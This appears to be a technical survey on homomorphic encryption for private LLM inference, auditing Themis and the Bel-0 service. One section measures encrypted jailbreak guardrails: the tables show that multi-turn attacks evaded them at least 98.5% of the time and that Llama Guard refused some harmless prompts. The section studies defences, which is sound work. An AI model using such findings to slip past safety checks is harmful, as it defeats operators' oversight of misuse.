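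An operator that has to return numbers can round them or add noise. Rounding is a step function, so it needs comparisons in CKKS, while TFHE can do it with a table lookup. Noise is easy to add, but the client can repeat a query and average it away. An ordinary service can prevent this by giving the same noisy answer each time a question is repeated. An encrypted service can't recognise a repeated question, because each encryption of it looks different. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* therefore recommends a query limit alongside the noise. It also suggests splitting the client's key among several parties so that every answer needs their approval, but notes that this doesn't help if they approve every request.

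Replacing some answers with random ones works no better. The server can do this without reading the answers, and *HE-OFT* tested it on a four-category news classifier. At ε = 8, the noise changed almost nothing. At ε = 1, where more answers are random, the service was right only 37% of the time, less often than if it had always guessed the most common category. A copy made from 100,000 answers still agreed with the original model on 77% of inputs. The noise also affects honest clients as much as those copying the model, whereas a query limit affects only clients that send many queries.

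### An encrypted safety check

A client can also use a model to do harm, for example with a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around its safety training. Ordinary services often run a *guardrail*, a separate check that blocks such requests. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) runs this check under encryption, alongside the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The server computes an encrypted score for how safe the request looks, subtracts a threshold, and applies a polynomial that approximates the sign of the result. This gives an encrypted number g that is close to 1 if the request passes and close to 0 if it doesn't. For each token, the server then returns

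g·Y + (1 − g)·R + noise,

where Y is a list with a 1 at the model's token and R is the same kind of list for a prepared refusal. If g is close to 1, the client decrypts the model's answer, and if it is close to 0, the client gets the refusal.

The noise is necessary because g is never exactly 0. With g = 0.01, the list might contain 0.99 at the refusal token and 0.01 at the token the server meant to suppress, and the client could read both. The server therefore adds random numbers large enough to hide the 0.01, scaled by 1 − g so that they almost vanish from permitted answers. The server draws new numbers for each query, so here too a client can reduce the noise by averaging repeated queries, and the operator has to choose the size of the noise to match its query limit.

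Min and colleagues tested three guardrails. Llama Guard is a separate language model that reads the prompt. JBShield checks the main model's internal values for warning signs, and GradSafe checks its gradients, which measure how the model's weights would have to change to produce a compliant answer. The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as the unencrypted ones for 99.7% of prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer, averaged over six kinds of attack, and the share of harmless prompts refused.

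| Guardrail | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 7.1% | 1.83% | about 140 GiB |
| JBShield | 11.0% | 0.06% | about 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 10.8% | 0.17% | about 110 GiB |

Encryption hardly affected the guardrails, but they were weak even without it. Only Llama Guard made a clear difference, and it still let through almost two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. Against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, all three guardrails let at least 98.5% of conversations through. The check adds no delay if it runs on a second graphics card, because it finishes before the model has written its 200 tokens. Llama Guard can instead share ciphertexts with the main model, which needs no extra memory but cuts the number of requests per batch from 16 to 8.

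### Who learns the verdict

In this design, the server never learns g. The client can usually tell from the refusal that it was blocked, and it can reword the request and try again. The operator can't see that one account has been refused 500 times, so it has no reason to suspend the account. Only a query limit restricts how often the client can try.

The refusal doesn't depend on the client's cooperation, since the blocked answer never reaches the client in readable form. However, Min and colleagues assume that the client follows the encryption protocol. A client that didn't could send values outside the expected range, which could make the classifier's polynomials give wrong results, as they can the model's. Preventing this requires the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier. The server also has to generate the whole answer itself, because a client that picked each token and sent it back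 could add text that the classifier had not checked.

The operator might also want to learn the verdict, but the client holds the key. If the client decrypts g and reports the result, the client can lie. If they share the key and the client helps to decrypt g without seeing the result, the client can't tell whether the ciphertext contains a verdict or part of its prompt. *HE-OFT* proves this for any protocol in which parties help to decrypt ciphertexts that a server presents. The remedy is to recompute the result or require a proof that the server evaluated the agreed function. Even a correctly computed verdict gives the operator one bit about every prompt, and the operator decides what the classifier looks for. Over thousands of queries, a classifier trained to recognise a particular diagnosis could reveal to the operator which of a doctor's patients have it.

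### Should the operator be able to look?

One view is that unreadable queries are the purpose of the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare confidential inference, from the user's side, to an end-to-end encrypted channel to the model, and write that the host should have no way to access the data. They also want users to be able to check that nobody logs it. On this view, any screening is an added function that the client didn't ask for and can't inspect. Screening can also block legitimate work. Llama Guard blocked 22 of 1,000 harmless prompts from a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and a doctor who asks about lethal doses is likely to write similar prompts.

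The opposing view is that an operator answerable for misuse needs a way to detect it. Min and colleagues point out that the encryption protecting a user's medical history also hides a jailbreak, so an operator may never learn that one succeeded. In an ordinary service, staff can read a suspicious conversation afterwards, which matters most for attacks spread over several messages, because automatic checks are weakest against them. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* also acknowledges that encryption makes filtering and auditing harder, and leaves the problem to future research.

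An encrypted check whose verdict the server never sees partly meets both demands. It reveals nothing about the prompt to the operator, so a client that cares only about secrecy has little reason to object, apart from wrongful refusals. It stops some harmful answers but gives the operator no evidence with which to investigate or report anyone.

The choice then depends on what the model can do and who may use it. For a service that summarises patient histories for hospitals under contract, verified accounts, query limits and text-only answers are probably enough, and reading prompts would defeat the purpose. A powerful general-purpose model that anyone can sign up for is a harder case, because the best guardrail in these tests still let most successful attacks through. Until such checks improve, the operator of such a model has good reason to offer encrypted access only to verified organisations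 and to withhold the model's most dangerous abilities from the encrypted version.

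## Assessing a complete service

Two systems from late 2026 run open-weight Meta models with 8 billion parameters under CKKS. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (September 2026) describes Themis, research code that anyone can download. Bel-0 is a public chat service that the Belgian company Belfort opened as a research preview on November 30.

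Themis's threat model assumes an honest-but-curious server and excludes malicious servers and side channels. It treats the weights, architecture, sequence length and running time as public. In Bel-0, a web page encrypts the question the user types. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that the server runs all 32 layers and picks each token under encryption. The table applies the requirement sheet to both systems.

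| Requirement | Themis | Bel-0 preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input and answer stay secret | Not at 128 bits, because the modulus is too large for the ring degree | No, because all users share one secret key |
| 2. Key stays secret over many queries | Only with sound parameters, an honest server and a client that keeps its raw results | No, because Belfort publishes the key's seed |
| 3. The right model runs | No guarantee against a dishonest server | No guarantee, because Belfort offers no proof |
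| 4. Weights stay secret | Not needed, because Meta publishes them | Not needed, for the same reason |
| 5. Answers reveal little about weights or training data | Not needed, because anyone can study the model directly | Not needed, for the same reason |

### Adding up Themis's modulus

The Themis paper gives parameters but no security level. The ring degree is 65,536, and the chain of moduli allows 37 levels, with 60 bits for the first modulus and 59 for each of the others. The ciphertext modulus therefore has

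60 + 37 · 59 = 2,243 bits.

The 128-bit security limit for this ring degree is 1,747 bits. Even if the 37 moduli already included the first modulus or the special ones, the total would still be about 2,180 bits.

The evaluation keys weaken security further. The server splits each ciphertext into five digits of up to eight moduli each, and the special modulus P has to be about as large as a digit, or roughly 470 bits. That brings the total modulus to about 2,715 bits. By the same hand estimate that gave 2¹³⁰ operations at the limit, an attacker with the evaluation keys needs about 2⁸³ operations, and one with only ciphertexts needs about 2¹⁰⁰. A machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would finish the 2⁸³ attack in under four months.

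The next ring degree, 131,072, allows 3,523 bits and would fix the problem, but every basic operation would take more than twice as long. Keeping the smaller ring would leave fewer levels and require more frequent bootstrapping. Either way, Themis's published running times don't apply to a version with 128-bit security. Its comparison with THOR, an older method for arranging numbers in ciphertexts, is still fair because both ran with the same parameters.

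There is also little evidence that Themis gives the right answers. Replacing the nonlinear functions with polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 on eight short text samples, but that test ran on unencrypted data. For the encrypted run, the table in the paper has "XXX" where the perplexity should be. The only test on encrypted data used one 128-token prompt, and all three runs gave the expected next token.

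### One key for everyone

According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, all users of the preview share one secret key, and the appendix to the company's white paper specifies the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext can therefore decrypt it. On the service's front page, *Encrypted chat*, Belfort promises that "only you can read the answer" but also asks visitors not to submit real sensitive data. The promise fits the planned service but is not true of the preview.

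Belfort shares the key because individual keys are slow to generate and upload. Generating a set takes an hour, according to WIRED's report as relayed in Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*. Each user also has to upload about 45 GB of evaluation keys once, which takes another hour at 100 megabits per second. The keys are almost three times the size of the model, which takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so a user who can manage them could download the model instead.

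Belfort says that testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys. The first requirement would then hold against an honest server if the parameters are sound. Faisal reports a stated security level of 128 bits, but the Themis arithmetic shows why an auditor should also ask for the ring degree and every modulus.

The keys are also too large to change for every conversation, since a new set takes about two hours and a 100-token answer takes about a minute. Belfort plans to give each user or organisation its own key. If a hospital's staff share a key, any employee who obtains a colleague's ciphertexts can read them, and all the staff's queries count towards whatever limit protects the key.

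### The client software and the stop signal

Users also have to trust the client software, as Belfort acknowledges, because it sees the prompt before encryption and holds the key. In the preview, this software is JavaScript that the browser loads from Belfort's own site. A dishonest operator could send one visitor a script that copies the prompt, without having to attack the lattice problem. An installed client with public source code would make this much harder, because outsiders could compile the code and compare the result with the distributed file.

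In Bel-0, the server picks the tokens, so the client doesn't have to decrypt each one and encrypt it again. This avoids one of the risks of ordinary encrypted chat. But the server streams the tokens one by one, and the client may close the connection when it decrypts the end-of-answer token. If it does, a malicious server can work out the key from where the answers stop, as in ordinary encrypted chat. Assuming a ring degree of 65,536, the 6,600 answers needed for half the key would take less than six days at Bel-0's speed instead of ten months.

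The client can prevent this by always accepting the longest possible answer. Bel-0 handles at most 513 tokens per request, and the prompt may take up 128 of them, so a full-length prompt leaves 385 for the answer. Generating all 385 takes almost four minutes.

The server would still see when a request arrives, its size and the user's network address. Belfort lists these and notes that any cloud service sees them.

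### Speed

The table includes THOR and MOAI, which ran BERT-base, a model about 70 times smaller than Llama 3 8B. The figures for these two and for the version of THOR adapted to Llama come from the Themis paper. The Bel-0 figures come from Belfort. One Belfort source, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), rounds the speed up to two tokens per second.

| System | Model | Encrypted prompt | Graphics cards | Time |
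|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | 128 tokens | one A100 | 602 s per input |
| MOAI | BERT-base | 128 tokens | one H200 | 141 s per input |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | last 128 of 4,096 tokens | eight RTX 4090 | 85 s for the prompt, then 33 s per token |
| THOR, adapted | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | one H100 | 1,652 s for the prompt |
| Themis | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | one H100 | 366 s for the prompt |
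| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | up to 128 tokens | eight B200 | under 5 s to the first token, then 1.7 tokens per second |

These times are not directly comparable, because the hardware and the amount of encrypted text differ. Themis's time also leaves out the client's work and covers only the prompt, so it doesn't measure how fast the system would write an answer.

Most of Themis's advantage over THOR comes from spending less time encoding weights, an operation that involves no encrypted data. The server must encode weights as polynomials before it can multiply a ciphertext by them. In the adapted THOR, this took 28 of the 59 seconds spent on a layer, because the layout required 425,984 separate pieces of encoded weights. Themis arranges the numbers so that the server can reuse each piece for up to 16 ciphertexts. Measured side by side, a middle layer took 11.1 seconds with Themis and 60.9 with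 THOR. Bootstrapping took only 2.3 of the 11.1 seconds, although it dominates the running time of many other systems. The oversized modulus reduces bootstrapping time because it provides more levels, so ciphertexts need fewer refreshes. A version with a secure modulus would lose part of this gain.

### What an encrypted token costs

According to WIRED, as reported by Clubic, Bel-0 produces two words a second, compared with 140 for an ordinary chatbot, and costs more than 600 times as much as a conventional model. The cost ratio is more useful than the 70-fold speed ratio, which understates the difference because Bel-0 uses eight graphics cards for a single request, while an ordinary server answers many users on one card.

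Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $357 per million tokens. If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, the preview's eight cards, which together generate 1.7 tokens per second, produce about 190 tokens per dollar. Reaching the estimate at the same rent would take about three tokens per second from each card, compared with 0.2 now.

It also matters whether those users share a key. A B200 has less than 200 GB of memory, so four users' evaluation keys would nearly fill it. The server would then have to keep swapping keys in and out, or serve users together only if they share a key. Operators who quote a price per token should say which approach they assume.

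De Poorter recommends Bel-0 for summarising and classifying documents, but its 128-token prompt holds only about 100 words. That is enough to classify a short note but not to summarise a patient's history. Each question also starts a new conversation, because longer exchanges need more context. Belfort says that extending the context requires spreading the prompt across several ciphertexts, adapting the attention step and readjusting the precision of the computation.

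### If the weights were secret

Meta has published the weights of both models, so an operator has no need to keep them secret. Someone who wants to copy a model or search it for training records can download it instead of paying for encrypted queries.

Public weights make the third requirement easier to check. The client can run a test prompt on its own copy of the model and compare the result with the server's answer. Catching a server that cheats on 5% of queries takes about 60 tests. With answers of 100 tokens, these would take Bel-0 about an hour and cost about $2 at Belfort's estimated price. The tests need individual keys, because a server that can read the prompts can recognise which ones are tests.

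An operator that used Bel-0's design with a secret model would first have to make sure that clients don't hold part of the model. If clients look up their own embeddings, as in Themis, they need a table with 4,096 numbers for each of about 128,000 tokens, which is more than 6% of the weights. Moving the lookup to the server adds a large matrix multiplication under encryption.

The next table estimates what other protections would add to a 100-token answer, which now takes about a minute.

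| Protection | Requirement | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always generating 385 tokens | 2 | about three more minutes, and almost four times the price |
| Proof of correct evaluation | 3 | more than an hour and a half, if proving takes 100 times as long as computing |
| Sanitising each token's number | 4 | about 5 seconds of processor time per token |
| Proof that the client's keys are well formed | 4 | unknown for 45 GB of keys |
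| Limit on queries | 5 | nothing for clients below the limit |

The factor of 100 comes from a single TFHE bootstrapping, so the estimate for the proof is very rough. The estimate for sanitising is firmer. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 needs 17 bits, which fit in five pieces of up to four bits, and each piece takes about a second on one processor thread. The server can continue generating with its own copy of the ciphertext while it sanitises the one it returns, so nine threads would be enough for 1.7 tokens per second. This excludes the time needed to convert the result from CKKS to TFHE first.

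The query limit would also become more important as prices fall. Collecting 16 million answers of 250 tokens, the scale of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described, would take one Bel-0 machine about 75 years. At 2,800 tokens per dollar, however, they would cost about $1.4 million, and a competitor could spread the work over many machines.

### Other ways to keep a prompt private

The main alternatives differ in whom the user has to trust. Users of attested hardware have to trust the chip makers, the code inside the enclave and anyone with access to the machine. In Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), the client and the enclave first agree on a fresh key. The processor and the graphics card then sign a statement with keys that the manufacturer burnt into them, and the client compares a hash of the running software with a published one. The hardware decrypts the prompt,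 as it does in NEAR's service, which Semafor covers in *startups bet on encrypted ai to win over privacy wary users*. According to Clubic, chatbots that use enclaves, such as Confer and Maple, run almost as fast as ordinary ones, but the TEE.fail attacks showed that a malicious employee or someone with physical access to the server can exploit the enclave.

Secret sharing between servers replaces trust in hardware with trust that the servers' owners won't cooperate. Together they could reconstruct the prompt, and the user cannot check that they don't. This approach is also slow. PUMA, a three-party system, takes five minutes per token, far longer than Bel-0.

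A user who runs the model locally has to trust only their own device and the downloaded weights. Running locally also meets the third requirement, because the user chooses which model runs. For a model with 8 billion parameters, which fits on an ordinary laptop, running it locally is the best choice for almost everyone.

With homomorphic encryption, the user has to trust the hardness of Ring-LWE, the circular security assumption and the client software, and has to trust the server to return a correct answer. It is a better choice than an enclave if the main worry is an insider at the hosting company, but a worse one if the worry is a wrong answer, since an attested enclave at least identifies the code that ran. Homomorphic encryption is worth its overhead only for a model that is too large for the client to run or that its owner won't release. Belfort's planned models, with 27 and 70 billion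 parameters, come closer to the first case. In the second, the operator has to meet the two requirements that neither Themis nor Bel-0 needs to address.

### Questions for an auditor

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Who can generate or read the secret key? | The client's source code, and a test with two installations, neither of which should be able to decrypt the other's ciphertexts |
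| How hard is the key to find? | The ring degree, every modulus including the special ones, the distributions of the secret and the noise, and a script that repeats the estimate with hybrid attacks included |
| Which software sees the prompt before encryption? | A signed client that an outsider can rebuild from source, rather than a script the operator can change at each visit |
| What does the server see besides ciphertexts? | Recordings of the client's traffic for two prompts of equal length, with matching sizes, times and numbers of messages |
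| How does the client react to a bad answer? | The same recording with a test server that returns random ciphertexts, which should show no difference |
| Do decrypted numbers leave the client? | Logs, feedback reports and support files from a test session, and, if the service shares scores, its noise bound and the number of answers that bound allows |
| Which model ran? | Answers to hidden test prompts, compared with an unencrypted copy, or a proof or hardware signature that identifies the weights |
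| Are the encrypted answers as good as the originals? | A comparison on thousands of fully encrypted prompts, including some that produce extreme values inside the network |
| What hides secret weights? | A proof with a simulator, the size of the flooding noise, the number of answers it covers, and a defence against malformed keys |
| How many answers would a copier need? | The results of a copying attack that the operator ran on its own model, next to the query limit |
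| What does the quoted speed or price include? | A timing at the stated security level, with the hardware, the share of the prompt under encryption, the number of users and whether each has a separate key |
| What happens if someone finds a better attack? | A rehearsed move to larger parameters, including the time clients need to generate and upload new keys, and a schedule for deleting the old keys and ciphertexts |
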